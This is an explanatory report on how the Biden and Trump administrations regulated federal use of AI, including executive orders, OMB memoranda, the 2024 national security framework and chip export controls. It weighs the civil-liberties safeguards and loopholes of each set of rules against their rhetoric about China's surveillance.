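# The Biden and Trump administrations on AI, China and civil liberties

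## What the Biden administration claimed and ordered, 2021 to mid-2024

Since 2021 the Biden administration and then the second Trump administration have held that the United States must stay ahead of China in artificial intelligence (AI). Officials in both have contrasted American freedom with the Chinese state's use of AI to watch and censor its citizens. Each president has therefore faced the question of how to compete with such a state without adopting its methods. Face recognition, location tracking and software that monitors social media are also useful to American police and border officers. How far these tools threaten civil liberties (the protections of the individual against the state, such as free speech, privacy, due process and freedom from unlawful search) depends partly on the rules a government writes for its own agencies.

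Biden issued his main rules on AI between October 2023 and October 2024. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025 and replaced Biden's national security memorandum in June 2026. He needed no vote in Congress because both documents were presidential directives.

### What a president can order

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. A presidential memorandum is similar but usually covers a narrower subject. The president's authority for both comes from the Constitution and from laws passed by Congress, so neither can override a statute. Agencies must obey both within those limits, and a later president can cancel either one without Congress.

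The director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issues memoranda on how agencies must carry out an order or a law. A new administration can cancel these too. In 2025 OMB rescinded and replaced the AI memorandum it had issued a year before.

Documents of this kind do not give citizens rights they can enforce in court, and they usually include a clause to that effect. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), the companion to Biden's later national security memorandum, disclaims "any right or benefit, substantive or procedural, enforceable at law". Someone whom an agency harms with AI may still have a case under the Constitution or a statute, but cannot sue merely because the agency skipped a check that the president had ordered. The executive branch itself is responsible for enforcing those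 checks.

Agencies also work under two sets of AI rules. One covers national security systems, which are government computer systems used for intelligence, military or similar work. The other, in OMB's memoranda, covers most other federal uses, from benefit claims to airport checks. A department can have both kinds of system, as the Department of Homeland Security does.

### Sullivan and Raimondo on AI and democracy

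Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security advisor, set out the administration's position on 13 July 2021 at a summit of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created in 2018. *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the National Security Commission* (Sullivan, 2021) divides the history of digital technology into three waves. In the first, people expected the internet to spread democracy. In the second, authoritarian governments struck back. China built a censorship apparatus behind its Great Firewall, then a video surveillance network called Skynet. Sullivan said Skynet and related programs combined hundreds of millions of cameras with face and gait recognition and pilot social credit systems. He said the aim was "algorithmic social control at a national scale", but acknowledged that none of it ran seamlessly. He said democracies still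 had to bring about the third wave, "a democratic technological ecosystem".

At the same summit, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said, "We can't let China write the rules around AI" (Fromer and Klein, 2021, *US and allies must set ‘democratic’ rules for artificial intelligence*). She wanted AI that was consistent with "our democratic values", which she said included openness, intellectual property, human rights and privacy. Leaders at the summit also cited the Chinese government's use of face recognition against the Uyghur minority, according to C4ISRNET's *Global leaders seek new technology partnerships to counter threat posed by China* (2021).

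"Democratic AI" is best taken as a label for this position. Sullivan did not use the phrase in his 2021 speech or in his speech at another technology summit in September 2022, and Raimondo spoke of AI consistent with democratic values. The position also mixed together who leads in the technology, who writes the international standards, and how a state uses AI on its own people.

Only the last of these is about civil liberties, and Sullivan said far more about them in China than in the United States. His example of American restraint was the Defense Department's ethics principles, which require its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. He also wanted investment in machine learning that preserves privacy. Defense One's *Sullivan* (2021) reported this as a way for democracies to work together and win the AI race, which makes privacy a competitive advantage. Sullivan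 admitted that democracies also faced surveillance and disinformation from the new technologies. An order Trump signed in December 2020 had given civilian agencies some general principles, but Biden's detailed checks on their use of AI came only in 2024.

### The chip controls of October 2022

The administration acted first on the foreign half of the argument. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies*, delivered on 16 September 2022, Sullivan (2022) dropped the old policy of staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. He said the United States now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. He wanted to stop competitors from using American technology "against us or their own people".

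Three weeks later, on 7 October, the Commerce Department announced new limits on chip exports to China. In *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022), the law firm Covington described Sullivan's speech as a preview of the limits. Exporters now needed a license to send China certain advanced chips, computers containing such chips, and equipment for making them. Americans also needed a license to support advanced chip production there. The rules rested on a statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so unlike an instruction to agencies, they bound private companies.

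The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the text of the main rule, gives three reasons for the controls: Chinese forces were using advanced computing to speed up military decisions and improve autonomous systems, Chinese weapons designers were using it for nuclear arms and hypersonic missiles, and the Chinese government was using AI surveillance tools "without regard for basic human rights" to monitor and track citizens. Human rights also had a small place in the licensing procedure. Most license applications for the new chips would face a presumption of denial, based on the risk of uses contrary to American security or foreign policy interests, and the Bureau counted the promotion of human rights among the foreign policy interests.

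So surveillance was a stated reason for the controls, but the military reasons mattered more. The Bureau of Industry and Security placed the chips in its "regional stability" category. It also widened the restrictions on 28 Chinese organizations already on its trade blacklist, and where it gave reasons for listing particular ones, it cited supercomputing, nuclear work and military ties. In the Bureau's press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), Alan Estevez, who ran the Bureau, spoke of keeping technology with military applications from China's military, intelligence and security services. Thea Kendler, an assistant secretary, spoke of the surveillance of citizens and added that American technological leadership was "about values as well as innovation".

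In a speech at MIT on 30 November 2022, Raimondo said that the restricted chips trained large AI models and powered China's "advanced military and surveillance systems" (*Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo on the U.S. Competitiveness*; date from Ambrose (2022), *Raimondo Spells Out Biden’s Strategy for Competing with China*). By January 2024, Sullivan was defending the controls on narrower grounds. He tied them to military modernization and insisted that they were "not about holding anybody back" (Council on Foreign Relations, *The Future of U.S.-China Relations*), which is hard to reconcile with seeking the largest possible lead. In the same speech, he looked forward to a new dialogue with Beijing on the risks of AI, which Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to in November 2023.

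The controls limited what China could buy. They did nothing to limit what an American agency could do with the same chips.

### Executive Order 14110

Biden turned to the domestic half on 30 October 2023, when he signed an order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) begins with eight principles:

1. AI must be safe and secure.
2. The government will promote innovation and competition.
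3. It will support workers.
4. AI policy must advance equity and civil rights.
5. Consumer protections continue to apply.
6. The government must protect privacy and civil liberties.
7. It must manage the risks of its own use of AI.
8. The United States should lead the world in safeguards as well as in technology.

China is not named in the order's statement of purpose, in these principles or in the rules for developers of large models. Biden came closest to mentioning it in the eighth principle, promising to promote AI safety with other nations, "including our competitors". The tone is very different from that of the chip controls a year earlier.

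Three of the principles bear directly on how the state treats individuals. On civil rights, Biden wrote that careless use of AI had already reproduced and deepened discrimination, and he wanted those who deploy it held to account, "including in the justice system and the Federal Government". On privacy, he wrote that AI makes it easier to extract, link and act on sensitive facts about people's identities, locations, habits and desires, and that people who fear someone is collecting their data may speak less freely. On the government's own use, he promised training for federal staff and AI that respects rights. These principles were statements of policy that agencies had to follow "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law", which left the agencies a good deal of discretion.

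The order was much more specific about private developers. Under the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense, Biden told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies building the most powerful general-purpose models. They had to disclose their training plans, who held the finished model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), how they protected those weights, and how the model performed in tests for dangerous abilities. Until Commerce set its own threshold, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any cluster that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second and met a standard for network speed. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations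 in about eleven and a half days.

Biden also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be used in cyberattacks. Resellers abroad would have to verify customers' identities and keep records of their payments and internet addresses. This part of the order concerned foreign rivals most directly, but it also named no country.

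Two days after the signing, Raimondo described the reporting duty at an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. In *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*, Raimondo (2023) also announced a US AI Safety Institute. She did not mention China either, and compared the task with the nuclear age, when hostile superpowers still found ways to cooperate. The institute would develop standards and tests for AI models, according to the Department of Commerce (2023). It would address dangerous models, which is a different problem from an agency misusing a model that works.

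In section 4.8 of the executive order, Biden ordered his staff to prepare a separate memorandum on AI that forms part of a national security system or serves "military and intelligence purposes", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *White House AI Memo Promises to Balance National Security Interests with Privacy*. The section also covered AI used by "adversaries and other foreign actors", as paraphrased in Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024). Biden signed the memorandum in October 2024.

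### M-24-10: the rules for civilian agencies

OMB issued the detailed rules for everyone else on 28 March 2024, in memorandum M-24-10. It had published a draft the previous November and received more than 200 written comments, according to its *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). Axios' *White House releases AI guidance for agencies* (2024) quotes Vice President Kamala Harris as telling reporters that she and Biden intended the policies to "serve as a model for global action".

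In *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, OMB director Young (2024) built the rules around two categories, "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI. AI is rights-impacting when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action about a specific person or organization. The decision or action must also have a legal or similarly significant effect on civil rights, civil liberties or privacy, on equal opportunities such as housing and jobs, or on access to important government services.

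"Principal basis" could let a lot through. An agency might argue that a face match was only a lead and that an officer made the real decision. Young partly closed that gap with a list of purposes that agencies had to presume rights-impacting if the AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome. The list included:

- limiting the reach of protected speech;
- identifying suspects, forecasting crime, reading license plates and monitoring social media for law enforcement;
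- assessing the risk that an immigrant poses, or tracking an immigrant's location;
- picking people out by their faces or other bodily features in public places;
- detecting emotions or deception.

Several of these technologies, including gait recognition, also appear in Sullivan's account of China. Young banned none of them. Agencies could use them if they carried out a set of minimum practices, so as far as this memorandum went, the difference from China was the checks on their use.

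Before using such a system, an agency had to write an impact assessment covering its purpose, its risks and the quality of its data. It also had to test the system in realistic conditions and have someone outside the development team review the results. It could not use the system unless the benefits meaningfully outweighed the risks. Afterwards, the agency had to monitor the system, have a human review it at least once a year, train its operators and notify the public. For rights-impacting AI, the agency also had to look for discrimination between groups, consult the people affected and notify anyone who suffered an adverse decision. Where practicable, it had to offer an appeal to a human and a way to opt out.

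Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply or stop using the system. Young left them several ways around that choice:

| Way out | Who decided | Ground | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | OMB | The agency could not feasibly comply in time | One year at most, with no renewal |
| Waiver of one or more practices | The agency's Chief AI Officer | The practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations | Written risk assessment, report to OMB within 30 days, yearly recertification |
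| Finding that a listed use does not meet the definition | The agency's Chief AI Officer | A documented assessment of the system and its context | Report to OMB within 30 days, yearly recertification |

Agencies also had to publish a summary of each waiver and finding, with its justification, as far as law and policy allowed. This was a real safeguard because outsiders could see which agencies had skipped which checks. A weakness is that Young made the same officer responsible for promoting AI within the agency and for deciding when checks on it could be skipped.

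In its *Fact Sheet* (2024), the White House used airport face recognition as an example of the new policy, saying travelers would "continue to have the ability to opt out" of face recognition by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) without delay and without losing their place in line. As "continue" implies, the option already existed, and the memorandum gave TSA a reason to keep it. Young required an opt-out to be prominent and easy to reach. But she also let a Chief AI Officer waive it if it would impose undue hardship on the agency, and she exempted AI used solely for criminal investigations or against fraud and cyberattacks. If an officer refused to let a traveler opt out, the traveler could complain to the agency but could not sue to enforce M-24-10, since Young wrote that it created no rights for the public.

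How well these measures worked would depend on the testing. The Washington Times (2024) reported that when reporters asked how the administration would verify that AI tools did no harm, a senior official promised very rigorous testing but gave no details.

The largest gap in M-24-10 was its deliberate exemption for AI that formed part of a national security system. The exemption depended on the system, not the agency, so the same kind of face-matching software could need all of M-24-10's checks in one office and none of them in another. Young also excused intelligence agencies from the minimum practices in their other systems, though she encouraged them to comply, and she let the Defense Department report totals instead of listing each use of AI. She noted that national security systems had their own policies, including the intelligence community's ethics principles and a Pentagon directive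 on autonomous weapons. For more specific guidance, she referred agencies to the memorandum that Biden had ordered in section 4.8, which was still seven months away.

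## The October 2024 national security memorandum and its limits on government AI

On 24 October 2024 Biden signed the national security memorandum he had ordered a year earlier in Executive Order 14110. Sullivan announced it the same day in a speech at the National Defense University in Washington, much of which was about the need to move quickly. He said American companies led the world in AI, but the country could have the best team and still lose "because we didn't put it on the field". He argued that military and intelligence agencies had to deploy AI faster than their rivals, and he doubted that those rivals would respect the same principles.

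Sullivan named China as the rival. He said that its government used AI to repress its own population and spread misinformation, and was building digital infrastructure "that can enable mass surveillance and censorship". He argued that safeguards would help American agencies keep up by speeding their adoption of AI, because officials hold back from using a system when they are unsure whether it is safe or reliable. As an example, he cited the early railroads, where safety standards let trains run faster.

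CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* adds a reason that Sullivan left out. Staff in a large bureaucracy worry about breaking rules they have never heard of, and they worry less when they have a list of banned uses and a procedure for approving risky ones. Breaking Defense's *Clear guardrails mean faster progress on AI* reports that officials who briefed reporters made much the same point, saying that agencies experiment less without clear policy and law.

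This is plausible, but it mainly supports clear rules, and a lax rule can be as clear as a strict one. Telling agencies that they could use any AI for any lawful purpose would also have removed a lot of uncertainty. Sullivan's other reason, that the United States could not lead the world in AI if people did not trust its systems, does more to justify strict rules.

### Three aims and no mention of China

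Biden's (2024) *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* set three aims for the government: to lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI, to use powerful AI for national security with appropriate safeguards, and to build international rules for AI with allies and partners. To pursue the first aim, he ordered faster visas for AI experts and better protection for AI companies against foreign spies. He also told the AI Safety Institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two leading models before their release. To pursue the second, he told agencies to make it easier to buy AI from companies that had not worked with the government before.

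Biden did not name China in the memorandum's public text. He wrote of "competitors", "strategic competitors" and "foreign state competitors", much as he had in the executive order. CSIS also notes the omission but reads most of the document as a plan for outcompeting China. A classified annex covers adversaries' use of AI, among other things.

Biden made the argument about values without naming anyone. Losing the technological edge, he wrote, would "erode safety, human rights, and democratic norms worldwide", and American leadership would help check the spread of "digital authoritarianism". On this view, the American lead itself protects human rights, a premise that suits an agency that wants to move quickly. Biden also listed the harms that American agencies might do with AI, including "inappropriate surveillance and profiling", which was more candid about the United States than Sullivan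 had been in 2021.

In a collection of expert reactions that Just Security published, Justin Hendrix, the editor of Tech Policy Press, counted sixteen uses of "democratic values" and said they made it easy to forget the underlying purpose, which was to put AI into every part of the country's military, intelligence and law enforcement work. Sullivan had spent much of his speech openly urging this.

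### What agencies could not do

The detailed limits are in the 2024 framework, which the White House published alongside the memorandum. The Deputies Committee of the National Security Council, a group of second-ranking officials from the main departments, could change the framework on its own. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had worked in Biden's White House, told Just Security that this was a good tactic because the rules could keep up with the technology. The same procedure would also make the rules easy to loosen.

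The framework covered AI already in use in national security systems as well as new AI. An agency first had to check the AI's purpose against a list of nine prohibited uses. Six of them bear directly on civil liberties. The White House told agencies not to use AI with the "intent or purpose" to:

- profile, target or track people "based solely on" their exercise of legally protected rights, such as free expression and assembly;
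- "unlawfully suppress or burden" free speech or the right to a lawyer;
- unlawfully disadvantage someone because of ethnicity, sex, religion or similar traits;
- detect a person's emotions, except for "a lawful and justified reason";
- infer a person's religion, race, sexual orientation or politics from biometric data alone;
- make the final decision on someone's immigration status, including asylum.

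The other three concerned casualty estimates, intelligence reports based only on AI, and nuclear weapons.

The framework forbids an analyst from using AI to track people "solely" because they attended a protest. If the analyst adds that some of the protesters had exchanged messages with a person under investigation, the ban no longer covers those protesters. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, wrote in Just Security that agencies can typically find an additional factor like this. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wrote there that the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI had long got around similar restrictions this way, with reasons "however vague or unfounded". The ban did need some qualification, because a person who attends rallies may also be planning a bombing. But the drafters did not require the other reason to be strong enough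 on its own, as they could have done.

The word "unlawfully" leaves a different gap. Using AI to suppress speech unlawfully was already illegal, so the ban took away no power that agencies had before. It did give staff a plain statement to cite when they objected to a project. But an agency's own lawyers would still be the first to decide what was lawful, and people who don't know about a secret program can't challenge that decision in court.

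The biometric ban covers software that guesses a person's religion from their face alone, but not software that combines the face with a name and a record of visits to a mosque. AI could still recommend refusing asylum as long as an official made the final decision. Because a busy official might simply accept the recommendation, the drafters required agencies to guard against "automation bias", the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily.

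Civil-liberties groups had wanted more restrictions. In a July 2024 letter that the Brennan Center (2024) published, twelve organizations, including the ACLU, asked the White House to ban or heavily restrict mass surveillance, emotion recognition, risk scoring, predictive policing and social media monitoring. Of these, the framework prohibited only emotion recognition, with an exception. It added no ban on mass surveillance, although Sullivan had just condemned the practice in China. Existing American surveillance law still applied.

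### Checks on high-impact uses

If a use was not prohibited, the agency had to decide whether it was "high impact". It was if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision or action that could create or worsen significant risks to, among other things, national security, civil liberties, privacy or safety. Agencies had to presume so when AI controlled or significantly influenced certain activities, including:

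- tracking or identifying people in real time by biometrics alone, for military or police action;
- classifying someone as a suspected terrorist or other security threat, where that could affect the person's liberty, job, immigration status or rights;
- determining someone's immigration status;
- anything on M-24-10's own lists of presumed uses, if it took place in the United States, affected a "U.S. person" (broadly, a citizen or permanent resident) or bore on immigration.

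This category covers much more than the bans do. It includes face recognition and social media monitoring at home, as well as the government's watchlists, and Patel found it the more interesting part of the framework. It covers less abroad. Monitoring a foreigner's social media overseas, for example, would count only if it bore on immigration, fell under another item or met the general definition.

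For a high-impact use, the agency had to follow minimum practices similar to those in M-24-10, including a written risk assessment, realistic testing and monitoring after deployment. It also had to show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives and make particular people accountable for decisions. Someone outside the development team had to evaluate the system, but only "to the extent practicable". That evaluator could be the Chief AI Officer, whose job included promoting AI in the agency.

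The biggest differences from the civilian rules concern what outsiders would learn:

| | M-24-10 | 2024 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | None | Nine |
| Notice of an adverse decision | People affected by rights-impacting AI | Federal personnel, including people with a job offer |
| Appeal to a human | The same people, where practicable | Federal personnel, where practicable |
| Yearly inventory of uses | Public, with exceptions | Sent to the national security advisor, with no duty to publish |
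| Public information on waivers | A summary of each, as far as law and policy allowed | Yearly totals, plus whatever civil-liberties officers could publish |

So a soldier was supposed to be told if an algorithm contributed to the Pentagon's decision not to promote them, but a traveler did not have to be told if one helped put them on a watchlist. Toomey called the lack of notice and redress "a huge hole". The guidance did suggest that oversight officials make sure agencies could handle complaints, but the traveler would have to suspect that AI was involved before complaining.

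### Waivers

An agency's Chief AI Officer could also waive one or more minimum practices for a particular system for up to a year, and then renew the waiver, according to AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), an unofficial copy of the framework. The officer had to consult the agency's civil-liberties and privacy officers or other relevant officials, and justify the waiver in writing. The grounds were much the same as in M-24-10, that following the practice would increase risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", but the framework also allowed a waiver if following the practice would cause exceptionally grave damage to national security.

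The "unacceptable impediment" ground is the loosest, because testing and review always slow an operation somewhat, and the officer who judged whether the delay was unacceptable worked for the agency that wanted the system. Exceptions could be renewed every year without limit, so a temporary one could last indefinitely.

The power to grant waivers also had limits. Officers could not delegate it. They had to report waivers to agency leaders immediately and to the department head and the national security advisor within three days, compared with 30 days under M-24-10. They also had to review every waiver annually. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang 2024) noted that no officer could waive a prohibition.

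### Who would check the agencies

The twelve organizations had warned in July that the national security agencies should not "grade" their own "homework". After the memorandum came out, Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council staff member, used the same image in Just Security to describe intelligence agencies overseeing their own waivers. Toomey wrote that agencies would "continue policing themselves", and the ACLU's press release, as Liang quoted it, said the policy "imposes few substantive safeguards on a wide range of AI-driven activities". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which had also signed the July letter, reached a similar view in *White House Publishes Memorandum and Framework for Governing the Use of AI* (2024), which described the oversight as mostly internal and the transparency rules as short on detail.

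Patel's criticism was the most specific. The framework relied on privacy and civil-liberties offices, and she pointed out that the Department of Homeland Security already had both. By her account, those offices had weak powers and lacked support from leaders, so they had failed to stop religious profiling, the surveillance of Americans for their political beliefs and the compiling of intelligence reports on journalists.

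Critics wanted a role for the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programs. In an earlier comment to the board, the Brennan Center had said that no other body in the executive branch independently examined national security AI. Neither the memorandum nor the framework mentions the board. Ashley Deeks, a former White House lawyer, said that Biden had not required agencies to report anything to Congress either.

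Civil-liberties officers had to describe every waiver in the reports that a 2007 law requires them to send to committees of Congress and the oversight board. The committees and the board could therefore have learned which checks an agency had skipped. Patel thought this potentially important, but said that such reports had often been sanitized.

Sullivan said that Biden himself had worried about enforcement. According to Breaking Defense, Biden asked over two or three months of discussions how they could be confident that the standards would hold "through crisis and contingency". The documents relied mostly on a chain of reports leading up to the national security advisor. That could work well under a president who cared whether the standards held, but there would be little else to constrain one who did not, because nobody could enforce the memorandum in court.

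Several analysts were more positive. Venkatasubramanian called the framework "more promising" than the memorandum and was encouraged that it banned anything at all. But when asked whether the documents placed meaningful limits on national security AI, he answered "kind of, maybe". Rosen said the documents began to replace a patchwork in which agencies followed different rules and were open to different degrees. In CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2024), a set of comments from a Washington security think tank, Vivek Chilukuri praised the emphasis on responsible use as a model for other countries. His colleague Paul Scharre liked the admission that AI could do harm by accident. Scharre also backed the call for speed, writing that a lead of 18 to 24 months over Chinese laboratories was of little use if the Pentagon was five to ten years behind the private sector in adopting AI.

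Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, which favors limited government, worried that the limits might be too strict. He told Just Security that China would not respect American guardrails, and that the government should therefore keep checking that its prohibitions did not rule out useful work. The six civil-liberties bans were so narrow that they seem unlikely to have hurt the United States much in a contest with China. The testing and paperwork required for high-impact uses were more likely to be a burden, but those requirements could be waived.

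Sullivan had a reasonable case that written limits need not slow agencies down. The ACLU and the Brennan Center were raising the partly different question of who would notice if an agency ignored those limits. They were right on that point, because almost everyone with the power to act on a violation worked for the president.

Agencies had 60 days to appoint Chief AI Officers and set up governance boards, which fell within Biden's term. They had 180 days to begin following the minimum practices, until about 22 April 2025, three months into Trump's term. Michael Horowitz, who until recently had worked on military AI at the Pentagon, said in Roll Call's *Biden’s AI national security memo calls for heavy lift* (2024) that implementation would be "absolutely critical" whoever won the election. Patel warned that the rules might not survive a new administration. They formally remained in force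 until June 2026, when Trump replaced the memorandum.

### Biden's last measures on China

On 14 May 2024, while the administration was writing these rules, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for the dialogue on AI risk that Biden and Xi had agreed to the previous November. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) lists officials from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator and censor, as part of the Chinese delegation.

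The Americans raised "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC", according to the statement quoted by Space Daily, and said both countries needed to keep lines of communication open. PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* reported that the Chinese side complained of American "restrictions and pressure" on AI. In his October speech, Sullivan called the meeting a "candid and constructive initial conversation" but said it had not reduced his concerns about repression. Bill Drexel of CNAS wrote that month that the discussions had not yet led to tangible action.

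The two governments found more common ground on nuclear weapons. The framework prohibited removing a human from actions critical to a president's decision to use them or to stop using them. On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the same principle of human control, which Liang described as a renewed commitment. CSIS thought the subject had probably come up in Geneva. The commitment was not a treaty, and Biden had nine weeks left in office. It also suited both governments, since neither had to change how it treated its own citizens.

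The last measure was another control on chips. Sullivan had previewed it in October as a "global approach to AI diffusion", meaning the spread of AI around the world. He wanted to protect the most advanced chips while giving other countries access to substantial computing power. Otherwise, he argued, they might build on Chinese infrastructure, with the surveillance and censorship it made possible. The Commerce Department issued the rule in January 2025. It let close allies buy advanced AI chips largely without limit, continued to bar China from buying them, and capped what most other countries could buy without special approval.

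This went well beyond the 2022 controls, which targeted China itself. Geoffrey Gertz of CNAS had already warned in October that limits on which countries could import chips made some governments fear that Washington alone would decide who got advanced AI. He said they were trying to depend less on American technology as a result. If he was right, a rule meant to keep countries away from Chinese systems could push some of them toward other suppliers.

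Raimondo defended the rule as limited to what mattered for national security. Good Morning America reported her saying that chips for gaming and some supply-chain activities were exempt. She acknowledged that the rule was very complex, and gave the public 120 days to comment and data centers a year to meet its standards. Biden had about a week left in office, so the comments would go to Trump's officials, and Raimondo said she fully expected that they might make changes.

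## Trump's 2025 revocation and the AI Action Plan

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, along with dozens of Biden's other orders. He put no AI policy in its place that day. The revocation ended the Commerce Department's instruction to collect reports from developers of the largest models. Documents that agencies had already issued under the order, including M-24-10, stayed in force.

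Three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made it national policy to strengthen the country's "global AI dominance" for the sake of the economy, national security and human flourishing (Federal Register, 2025). Trump told three of his advisors to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind any actions that conflicted with the new policy. OMB had 60 days to revise M-24-10, and the advisors had 180 days to write an action plan.

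Trump wrote in his order that existing policies were "barriers to American AI innovation" and that AI systems had to be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". His advisors later wrote in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) that Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". The word "foreshadowed" implies that this regime did not yet exist, and Biden had mostly asked developers for information without telling them what they could build. The complaint was also about the regulation of private companies, so it does not explain why the government should loosen the checks on its own use of face recognition. Yet M-24-10, which set those checks, was one of two memoranda that Trump singled out for revision. Trump did not mention China, privacy or civil liberties in his order.

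The review also covered Biden's 2024 national security memorandum, but Trump initially left it in place. For over a year, agencies followed Trump's rules for their civilian systems and Biden's for their national security systems.

### What M-25-21 kept and dropped

OMB director Russell Vought replaced M-24-10 with memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), on 3 April 2025. The White House said the change removed "unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions", according to ML Strategies' *OMB Issues New Guidance for the Federal Government’s Use of AI* (2025). But in the memorandum Vought also promised "strong safeguards for civil rights, civil liberties, and privacy" and kept much of Biden's structure.

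The Trump administration merged the old "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" categories into a single "high-impact" category, as JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* explains. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on rights or safety. Agencies must apply the minimum practices to any such use or stop it.

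| | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic testing, impact assessment, monitoring, operator training | Required | Required |
| Review by someone outside the development team | Required | Required |
| Weighing risks and benefits | Benefits must meaningfully outweigh risks | An official signs to accept the risk |
| Discrimination between groups | Agency must look for it | Impact assessment covers plans to reduce "unlawful discrimination" |
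| Notice of an adverse decision | Required for rights-impacting AI | None |
| Appeal to a human | Where practicable | "When appropriate" |
| Opting out | Where practicable | Only in pilot programs, "when possible" |
| Views of the people affected | Agency must consult them | Agency offers a way to send feedback, where appropriate |

Vought kept the technical checks almost intact and mainly cut the rules that let individuals find out about the use of AI or refuse it. He kept appeals, but people who never learn that AI contributed to a decision have little reason to appeal on that ground. The Biden White House had used TSA's face recognition to advertise its policy, but OMB's rules no longer required the agency to let travelers opt out.

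He also narrowed the list of uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact. Under M-24-10, a listed use counted if AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome. Under M-25-21, it counts only if AI is a principal basis for a decision or action, which is nearly the same as the general definition of high-impact AI. An agency can therefore again avoid the high-impact label by calling a face match a mere lead. Face matching, social media monitoring by law enforcement and risk assessments of immigrants stayed on the list, but emotion detection was removed.

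Each agency's Chief AI Officer still grants waivers, on the same grounds and with the same reporting duties as under M-24-10. But a White House fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk described these officers as "change agents and AI advocates, rather than overseeing layers of bureaucracy". Under Biden they had been responsible for both promoting AI and overseeing its use, and the White House now gave priority to promotion.

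### The April 2026 deadline

Vought gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to document the minimum practices, sixteen months after the deadline in M-24-10. FedScoop asked 28 agencies about their progress for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the required entries for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and had pulled back or retired four others. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended any use that fell short. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, though its inventory showed an unfinished monitoring plan and no independent review.

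The Energy Department removed the high-impact label from two Microsoft Copilot tools, and the Environmental Protection Agency removed it from a records system. These decisions may well have been correct, since an office assistant rarely determines anyone's rights. The departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services did not respond to FedScoop or post updated inventories.

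FedScoop found hardly any waivers, though they had looked like the big loophole in both administrations' rules. The Energy Department had one, for a document search tool at Los Alamos that was not even high-impact. Agencies can avoid the rules more easily by finding that a tool is not high-impact. That finding removes all the required practices, and an agency has to send it to OMB only on request. A waiver removes only the practices it names and must go to OMB within 30 days.

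### Homeland Security and face recognition

The Department of Homeland Security is the hardest test of these rules because it runs border control, immigration enforcement and airport screening. In January 2026 it listed more than 200 uses of AI, 37 percent more than in July 2025, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). Much of the growth came from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). MeriTalk counted 30 uses involving face recognition.

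The department rated 51 uses as high-impact. Another 46 were on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact, but officials decided they did not meet the definition. One was ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir that extracts information from warrants and criminal records for deportation officers. The department reasoned that ELITE only produced "normalized address data", which was not a principal basis for any decision. That is a very narrow reading, since officers need an address to find and arrest someone. In October 2026, Kimery (2026) reported in *ICE voter data, nonprofit investigations expose expansive surveillance machinery* that ICE planned to add enriched election data to ELITE.

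The department did rate Mobile Fortify, a phone app that agents use to photograph someone's face and compare it with government records, as high-impact. ICE and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) began using it in May 2025. EPIC (2025), which led a coalition asking ICE to stop using it, said that people could not refuse a scan and that ICE would keep the data for 15 years, even for American citizens. In the coalition's letter, EPIC added that ICE had not done a privacy impact assessment specifically for the app.

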